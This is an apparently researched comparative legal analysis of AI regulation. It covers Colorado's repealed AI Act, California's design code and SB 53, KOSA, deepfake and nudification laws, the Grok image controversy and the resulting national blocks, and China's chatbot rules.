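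xAI argued that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It also objected that the law was vague, burdened commerce between states and denied equal protection. The Justice Department made only the equal-protection argument, claiming among other things that the law "compels discrimination" (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). It was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order of December 2025, according to the National Law Review.

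Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement, so no judge decided whether the duty was constitutional. The lawsuit probably made repeal more urgent, but it did not determine the replacement's content. The working group had published its proposal about three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. Industry pressure and the governor's objections therefore explain the outcome at least as well as the First Amendment does.

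The federal campaign continued after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still named the Colorado law.

### What Colorado kept

The table compares the 2024 law with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced it.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
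| Risk programme and yearly assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for many small ones | Removed |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Required, including tests for bias | Required, but shorter |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
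| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, data used and its sources | Description within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Under the new law, the rejected hotel applicant can learn that software influenced the decision and ask a person to reconsider it. That person must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply accept its result. The right to correct data won't help her, because the gap in her work history is real and the law doesn't require the chain to correct a score. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the software disadvantages women in general. If she suspects that it does, she can bring a claim under Colorado's older discrimination law, and the new statute divides fault for such claims between developer and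 deployer. She would have to gather the evidence herself, though the 2024 law would have required the chain to collect it.

The "reasonable care" standard may survive informally. Goodwin expects businesses to keep using AI governance frameworks to show that they were careful (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Companies that already had lawyers working on the question are probably the most likely to do so.

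Enforcement of the new law will be modest at first, because the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time position for the first year. The court's order on the 2024 law also covers any law that replaced it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general may not act on violations that occur before, or within 14 days after, the court rules on xAI's next request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

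### California's design code and the duty to assess

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modelled on a British code for children's data. It applies to online services that children are likely to use. Before launching a new feature, a company had to assess whether its design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce the risks. The act also requires companies to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. It bars them from using a child's data in ways they know to be "materially detrimental" to the child, and from using "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

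NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued, and a federal judge blocked the whole Act in September 2023, before it took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept the block on the risk assessment requirement. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on which lawful content might harm children and pushed them to restrict that content. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* praised the ruling but noted that courts often uphold privacy rules that do not depend on content.

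This ruling is the most serious legal obstacle to copying the foreign duties in the United States. British, European and Australian law all require companies to write down the risks their services create, including risks from the content people see. The ruling was preliminary and binds only courts in the western states, but a company could use the same argument against an American version of Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act. A duty to assess risks that do not depend on content, such as strangers contacting children or apps revealing their location, would be easier to defend.

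The judge blocked the whole Act again in 2025, and the Ninth Circuit overturned much of that order on 12 March 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The court lifted the injunction against the age-estimation rule and the definition of covered services. It kept the blocks on the data-use restrictions and the dark-patterns ban that NetChoice had challenged, because those provisions were probably too vague, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). For example, a video app that suggests sad songs to 15-year-olds might harm one and comfort another, and the code gives the company little help in deciding which effect counts.

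Supporters think better drafting can solve this. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could delete the vague terms and keep the substance, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid them. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting California, reads the decision as a guide for legislators in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. She also notes that in September 2025 the same court largely upheld a California law against addictive social media feeds. That law regulates particular features, which supports the view that courts accept precise design rules more readily than broad duties.

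### The Kids Online Safety Act loses its duty in the House

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. Its central provision was a duty of care to protect minors from listed harms. Critics feared that officials would use it against lawful material they disliked, such as information for gay and transgender teenagers. In early 2024 the sponsors limited enforcement of the duty to the FTC, excluding state attorneys general. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 that July, but it stalled in the House. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025 with a further revision. EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* describes the revision as meant to stop the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of protected speech.

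These concessions did not persuade House Republicans. They rewrote the bill at least three times, partly to protect it from legal challenge, and dropped the duty of care, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House passed its version 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026, as part of a package called the KIDS Act. Blumenthal and Blackburn called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee approved its own version, which keeps the duty of care. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

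The House and Senate texts differ less than the argument over them suggests. Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the House text still requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the supply of drugs, alcohol or gambling, and financial harm from deception. The Senate text requires reasonable care in design and adds eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and certain depressive and anxiety disorders linked to compulsive use. The House kept harms that mostly involve illegal conduct and removed those that may come from lawful content or from design. British ministers made a similar choice for adults in 2022 but kept the wider duty for children.

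The definitions would also leave a gap for AI. The House duty applies only to platforms where users can find and follow one another and whose main purpose is sharing user-generated content. A chatbot that talks to each teenager privately does not meet that definition, and the Senate's additions (games, messaging and video streaming) do not obviously include it. Either bill could therefore pass without covering conversations like those in the Raine case.

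### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed a duty on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Wiener had weakened the standard from an earlier version, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

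OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, whose company later sued Colorado, supported it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost rather than their use, so it could burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. He convened a group of experts rather than replacing the bill with a broader duty, and the group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency.

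Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

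SB 53 holds a company to its own promises rather than to the state's judgment of what is reasonable. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, but may break the law by missing a step in a strict one. Public criticism is the main pressure against setting low standards. SB 53 is more than a disclosure rule, because the state can punish a company that breaks its promises. It does not cover ordinary harms, however common. Three million sexualised images would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, and would not have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047.

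### Vagueness, speech and small firms

Opponents of these laws regularly call "reasonable care" too vague, although American juries apply that standard every day in negligence cases and courts are now applying it to chatbots. Negligence law judges one injury after the event, whereas a statutory duty requires a company to predict what a regulator will accept. Colorado's presumption would have been a sensible answer to this problem if the rules had been ready. Precise laws draw the same complaint. Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado's narrower replacement gives businesses too little certainty. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw called this promise undefined and not binding, and asked for at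 least a year to comply after the final rules.

The speech objection is stronger, but its strength depends on the harm. A duty to reduce harmful content for teenagers puts pressure on lawful speech, as the Ninth Circuit held. Rejecting a job applicant is an act, and discrimination law has long covered such acts even though employers use words to perform them. xAI's claim that Colorado was regulating speech might well have failed for a hiring tool, but it would have been stronger if the state had tried to change the general model behind the tool. Even disclosure rules face First Amendment suits. xAI challenged a California law on training-data transparency, lost its first request for an injunction, and appealed.

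Compliance costs for small firms are the problem legislators can do most to reduce. Colorado exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme and assessments, if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. The Senate's KOSA gives smaller platforms longer to answer reports, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. These thresholds also leave gaps, because the nudification sites described earlier are often small businesses, and a ten-person company can rank thousands of job applicants with software it bought. An exemption based on the number of people affected would fit the risk better than one based on the number of employees.

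### Duties that nobody enforced

The duties of care in Colorado's AI Act, SB 1047 and KOSA never took effect, and courts blocked California's risk assessments before companies had to produce any. There are therefore no investigations, penalties or court rulings to show how well these duties would cover new harms or how companies would get round them.

The loopholes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and South Korea's deepfake offence are well known because police, victims and defendants have tested those laws. An unenforced general duty can look more complete simply because nobody has tried to evade it. But the failure of these American bills doesn't show that such duties would be ineffective against harm, since it mostly reflects their opponents' strength and American speech law. Evidence from Britain and the EU helps, but their duties operate under weaker constitutional limits, and an American version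 that survived in court would probably cover less.

The statutes' wording still supports some conclusions about coverage, such as that Colorado's law would not have applied to Grok's images. It is much weaker evidence of whether an annual assessment would have led the hotel chain to find the bias in its software.

Colorado may at least produce evidence about the narrower approach. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year how many cases the state has brought against developers and deployers, how many received a chance to correct a violation, and how many failed to do so. The requirement expires in 2030.

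## The cases compared on coverage, speed, loopholes and overlap

Colorado replaced its duty of care before any company had to meet it, so that case can be compared only on wording. The other eight can also be compared on dates. The table gives the main gap in each case, its cause and whether it was predictable. The last three columns show the number of days from the first public reports to the first official action, the first new binding rule and the first penalty.

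| Case | Main gap | Cause | Predictable? | Official action | New rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, sexual deepfakes | Making a fake privately; viewing one | Offence required a purpose of distribution | Yes, press reports in 2022 | about 105 | about 155 | No date found |
| US, intimate deepfakes | Private making, bikini images, tools | Definitions of the act and the image | Yes, from the text | 14 | 139 (passed before the reports) | None |
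| UK, child abuse imagery | Models and manuals | Ban covered images only | Yes, from the text | 660–780 | Enacted after about 1,140, not yet in force | Under 660, for images |
| US, election robocalls | A cloned voice | No deepfake law in New Hampshire | Yes, other states had acted since 2019 | 1 | 18 | 213 |
| US, companion chatbots | Harmful private conversations | Deepfake laws require a real person's image or voice | Yes, Italy's order of 2023 | about 60 | about 385 | None |
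| UK, Online Safety Act | Images made in the separate Grok app | Definition of a regulated service | Yes, Ofcom's letter of 2024 | 5 | 37 (passed before the reports) | None |
| EU, DSA and AI Act | Separate app and nudification sites | Size threshold; closed list of bans | Yes, the Almendralejo case of 2023 | 26 | 336 | None |
| Australia | Bikini images; many adult fakes | Classes of material borrowed from film classification | Yes, from the text | under 14 | Enacted after 329, not yet in force | None |
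| Colorado | Every harm except discrimination | Duty tied to one harm | Yes, from the text | – | – | – |

### How the days are counted

The rows for American intimate deepfakes, the UK's Online Safety Act, the EU and Australia all count days from the first reports about Grok. Sources date those reports only to late 2025, so the count starts on 31 December. The European Commission opened its case 26 days later, on 26 January. If the first reports came in mid-December, all these figures are about two weeks too low. Where only the month of an event is known, the count uses the 15th and may be off by two weeks in either direction.

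An official action is the first public step by an authority, such as a letter, an order or an investigation. A new rule counts from the day it began to apply, and a penalty is a fine, a sentence or an agreed payment. "None" means no penalty for that harm had become public by early December 2026. South Korea's 105 days are counted to the nationwide crackdown, but police may have been investigating individual suspects earlier. The British child abuse row starts in March 2023, when the IWF found the first guide to making AI images. Official action in that row is given as a range because the Home Office proposal can be dated only to the first four months of 2025.

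The choice of starting point changes these times more than a two-week error would. South Korea's new offence took about 155 days from the first television report, but only 52 from the list of schools that spread online in August 2024. New York's chatbot law took about 385 days from the Setzer lawsuit and about 1,000 from Italy's order against Replika. If the American count started with the first sexual deepfakes in 2017, the federal offence would have taken more than seven years.

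Almost every gap was predictable, but a reader who already knows about a harm can usually find the words that exclude it, so warnings made beforehand are stronger evidence. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) criticised UK law in July 2025 because making an intimate deepfake was still lawful, and it remained lawful until February 2026. AUDRi (2024), a digital rights group, warned in January 2024 that protection against deepfakes varied from country to country and that no international convention dealt with them.

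DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes, went on sale in 2019, two years before ministers published the draft Online Safety Bill. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* is therefore wrong to defend the Online Safety Act on the grounds that nudification apps did not exist when officials were drafting the bill.

### Harm, act, actor, service and time

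The cases show that narrow statutes and general duties can both have gaps in every element, whereas theory predicted that narrow statutes would miss harms and general duties would miss services.

| Element | Gap in a narrow statute | Gap in a general duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Bikini images (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Lawful material that harms adults (Online Safety Act) |
| Act | Making a fake and keeping it (South Korea until 2024) | Generating an image that nobody can share (Online Safety Act) |
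| Actor | Toolmakers (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Companies too small for the heaviest duties (DSA) |
| Service | General assistants, arguably (New York's chatbot law) | Standalone chatbots (Online Safety Act) |
| Time | A video posted 31 days before a vote (Texas) | Conduct before the duty starts (Australia, until late 2027) |

The prediction works best for laws about images. South Korea, Texas and the US Congress all defined a harmful image or act too narrowly, and Ofcom could not investigate the Grok app because of the definition of a service. The prediction fails for companion chatbots. New York and California wrote narrow statutes, but the main doubt is about the service, namely whether ChatGPT counts as a companion. The prediction fails in the opposite direction for Australia's new duty, which covers most kinds of online service but has a closed list of harms to adults. Colorado's duty dealt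 with a single harm, so it was general only in the steps it required.

Britain's ban on indecent pseudo-photographs is the clearest exception. This narrow law covered images made by any method, but not the tools used to make them. Which elements the drafters limited therefore predicts gaps better than whether a law is narrow or general. The DSA covers an open-ended set of harms but only certain services, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act limits both.

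A general duty can also have a gap that no criminal offence has, because the company writes its own risk assessment. The company can omit a danger, or record it each year and do little about it. X left Grok out of all three of its reports. Vergnolle treats this as a problem of scope, since a platform can decide for itself which connected products to assess. She wants the European Commission to define a related system, so that platforms cannot leave one out. Meta recorded the risk of scam advertisements in its first four annual reports, but the Commission alleges that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout.

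### Opening a case and ending it

Authorities that already had a usable law usually moved quickly. New Hampshire had only its ordinary election laws, Ofcom had a general duty and California's attorney general had laws of both kinds, but each acted within two weeks. South Korea was slower to launch its crackdown although its deepfake offence was already in force, perhaps because no regulator had the job of watching Telegram. The comparison is rough, because Grok also drew worldwide attention and the scandal in South Korea's schools at first did not.

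Ending a case takes far longer. The Commission took 718 days to fine X in its first DSA case and another 222 to accept X's remedies, going by the date in Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The dispute continues, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. The Grok case was still open after 311 days.

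The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban produced its first conviction in April 2026, according to DuckDuckGoose's *Deepfakes and Consent*, about eleven months after it took effect. The first DSA case took more than twice as long, but X could afford to contest every step, whereas the defendant here was one man who pleaded guilty. Harder criminal cases are also slow because, according to UN News (2026), police lack specialists in digital forensics, platforms are slow to share data across borders, and evidence disappears while copies multiply.

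Legislatures also add delay between passing a law and applying it. The European Union adopted its nudification ban on 8 July 2026 and gave providers until 2 December, 147 days later, to comply. UK ministers took more than seven months to bring the creation offence into force, and the first law that Parliament passed after the Grok reports, the Crime and Policing Act, came on day 119. In February 2026 Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* said the chatbot loophole had been "identified and addressed in weeks". The government had announced an amendment by then, but it did not open its consultation on the actual rules until December.

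A general duty can change without a new statute, which saves some of this time. The Commission opened a consultation in November 2026 on updating its 2024 election guidelines to deal with generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026), while the Texas law still has its 2019 wording. But the guidelines are not binding, and it is unclear how the Commission would treat a platform that ignored them.

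### The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia

The quickest measures against Grok were national blocks and bans, which did not come from a duty of care or a deepfake law. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026, ten days into the count, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January (Fortune, 2026), and X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to SoyaCincau (2026), the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, and the regulator found that this did not address risks from Grok's design and operation. The regulator cited section 233 of a 1998 communications law, which covers obscene and offensive material online. Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* adds that the regulator ordered internet providers to block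 Grok's websites and mobile app.

The block lasted twelve days. Officials met the company on 21 January, and Wong's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026) reports that the regulator restored access on 23 January after confirming the new measures. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that the Philippines and Indonesia had also restored access by 26 January, though it is the only source for the Indonesian date.

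Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, rejects religious conservatism as the main explanation, since other conservative countries did not act. She points instead to existing statutes and years of practice in blocking pornography and gambling sites. The important difference from Britain is probably the remedy. Ofcom must ask a court to make internet providers block a service, while the Malaysian regulator ordered the block itself and made the company show that Grok was safer before lifting it, so for twelve days the delay hurt X rather than the people in the pictures.

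The result is hard to credit to the blocks, because X had already limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and other governments were pressing it too. A block also stops every lawful use of a chatbot, and Trajano warns that users may get round it or move to services with fewer rules. Broad indecency laws cover much more than deepfakes. Fortune reports that Indonesia has used its 2008 Pornography Act to charge people who sell pictures of themselves on OnlyFans.

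### China's run of narrow rules

China has dealt with AI through a series of administrative rules, each for one kind of service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the dates:

- recommendation algorithms, from 1 March 2022
- "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic media such as deepfakes, from 10 January 2023
- generative AI services, from 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT
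- human-like chatbots, from 15 July 2026

China's chatbot rules took 200 days to go from draft to taking effect. The internet regulator published the draft on 27 December 2025, closed the consultation on 25 January and adopted the final text with four other agencies on 10 April, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* and Digital Policy Alert. Nebraska enacted its chatbot law four days later, but that law will not apply until July 2027.

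The Chinese rules also require more than the first American ones. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18 and must have a way to identify minors. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whereas New York requires a referral to a crisis service. Providers must not design a service to replace social contact or induce addiction, and must submit a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users. The rules cover a narrow subject, but an assessment before launch is usually part of a general duty.

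China acted quickly but still left gaps. IAPP says that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on companions and AI agents, and the draft came almost three years after Italy's order against Replika. The 2026 rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education where there is no continuing emotional interaction, so it is unclear, as in New York, whether they cover a homework helper that slowly becomes a confidant. They probably do not cover providers abroad. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

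China's agencies could move fast because they needed no legislative vote and had little reason to fear that a court would strike down their rules. The same rules forbid chatbots to spread rumours or offend "socialist core values". A British minister could perhaps move as fast using the new power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation. An American state that tried to would face the kind of lawsuit that suspended Minnesota's law.

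### Would the tool bans catch a careless general model?

Suppose the photo app Atelier blocks the word "naked", but customers soon find that a politer phrase produces a nude picture every time. The company did not build the app for this and advertises it for trying on clothes. The tool bans would treat the app very differently.

| Law | Test | Does it catch Atelier? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse image-generators | Made or adapted to create such images | No, unless someone adapts it |
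| UK, nudification tools | Capability or purpose, depending on the reading | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Foreseeable, repeatable output without adequate safeguards | Yes |
| Minnesota (on hold) | Lets users nudify a real person | Yes, even with good safeguards |
| California | Knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids | Only with proof of knowledge or recklessness |

*Computing* described the British government's plan as a ban on supplying tools "specifically designed or adapted" for nudification, which gives some support to the narrower reading of the offence. Under that wording, a seller could avoid liability by calling the same software a photo editor, unless prosecutors could prove what it was for.

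Some evidence counts under the EU test but would be mostly irrelevant under a purpose test. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Under the AI Act, such low staffing would help show that safeguards were inadequate.

A company can answer the EU test by pointing to a filter that looks good on paper, and the California test by avoiding any system that would detect abuse. The Minnesota test leaves little room for evasion, but a company's efforts to prevent abuse don't count in its favor.

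The EU may end up with two tests, one in criminal law and one in the AI Act. Contrario ICL's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Harm* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wants the criminal law on child abuse to cover AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes. Prison would then depend on the system's purpose, while careless providers of general models would face fines under the AI Act. This division seems sensible because criminal courts are reluctant to jail people for failing to foresee every prompt.

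### How the laws feed, repeat and block one another

General duties often rely on narrow crimes to define what they cover. Ofcom's case over fakes of adults depends on the offence of sharing them, and the Commission's questions to app stores under the DSA followed from the new ban in the AI Act. Amending a narrow crime can therefore improve the general duty too, and a badly drafted crime, such as one that leaves out bikini images, weakens both laws.

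Some duplication is useful. For example, the UK's data protection regulator could investigate the Grok app when Ofcom could not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also treats the AI Act's bans as overlapping with the GDPR and the DSA. But overlap makes things harder for companies and for victims, who may not know which office to approach. In China the overlap is deliberate, and a companion app must follow the rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI as well as those for companion apps.

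Laws obstruct each other when one forbids what another needs. Britain's ban on abuse images stopped developers from testing whether their models would produce them, until Parliament created a defence. The EU has a similar conflict over detection. CameraForensics' *Child online safety legislation* (2026) reports that the EU let online services' legal basis for searching for child abuse material lapse, and quotes the IWF's concern about "legal uncertainty". The charity Thorn found that reports to the main American clearing house fell by almost 60% during an earlier seven-month lapse. Thorn has an interest because it builds detection tools, and fewer reports do not mean less abuse. Still, a platform can hardly reduce a systemic risk under the DSA if it fears that searching for the material is unlawful.

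In the United States, the obstacle is federal law. California's rule on removing election deepfakes failed under Section 230, and its rule on publishing them failed under the First Amendment. Australia will create a different obstacle in late 2027 if its new duty replaces working codes before the commissioner has tested the duty in court.

### Studies that compare countries

Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025) is the closest published comparison of law on a single AI harm. Its researchers read statutes and cases from the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, including 279 statutes and 65 cases from North America. They used the doctrinal method, which examines what the law says and mostly sets aside its social effects.

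They found the old British and Australian definitions broad enough to cover realistic AI images, and reported an early English case in which a man who made such images with AI received 18 years in prison. Other rules left gaps. Two New Zealand laws require harm to an identifiable person, so they do not cover an invented child. Canada exempts some material made only for private use, which resembles the result of the Anderegg case in the United States. In England and Wales, possessing a cartoon image was an offence but making one was not. They found no case in Australia or New Zealand that held a developer criminally liable.

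The five countries are all wealthy democracies with related legal traditions, so agreement among them is weak evidence about Indonesia or Brazil. There was little case law when the researchers wrote, and they suggest repeating the study in five to ten years.

Two other comparisons cover intimate deepfakes of adults. Ardiansyah and Eddyono, in *Indonesia Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery Laws*, also rely on reading statutes. They compare six countries, including South Korea, China and Australia, on criminal bans, platform accountability, remedies for victims and penalties. A review that the UK government commissioned from Humane Intelligence looked at practice as well. MLex's *AI-generated image abuse poses cross-border enforcement challenges, UK review finds* (2025) reports that the review found inconsistent enforcement even in the UK, Australia and South Korea, which have specific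 laws. The review called for more safety by design five months before the Grok incident.

The widest study, *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), coded 409 laws, bills and policies on harmful online information, adopted or proposed between 1995 and 2025, using more than 70 variables for each. Governments produced 11 of these instruments in 2016 and 71 in 2025. The newer ones concentrate on particular harms. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of instruments with child safety provisions rose from 14% to 50%, and the share with election provisions rose from 9% to 31%. Rules aimed at platforms also increased, so provisions on particular harms and duties on companies have been growing together.

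New measures have mostly added to older ones instead of replacing them. But repeated amendment, as in South Korea, is unusual. Of 151 jurisdictions with a binding law, about 85% have one main law that they have changed little or not at all. Some of those laws are too recent to have needed amendment, so the figure is weak evidence that they were well drafted.

The data come mainly from searches in English, and a second expert checked only a sample of entries. The researchers make no causal claims, so a count of laws cannot show which kind reduces harm. They also leave out laws below the national level, and so miss most of the American experiments with narrow laws, such as state statutes on deepfakes and chatbots.
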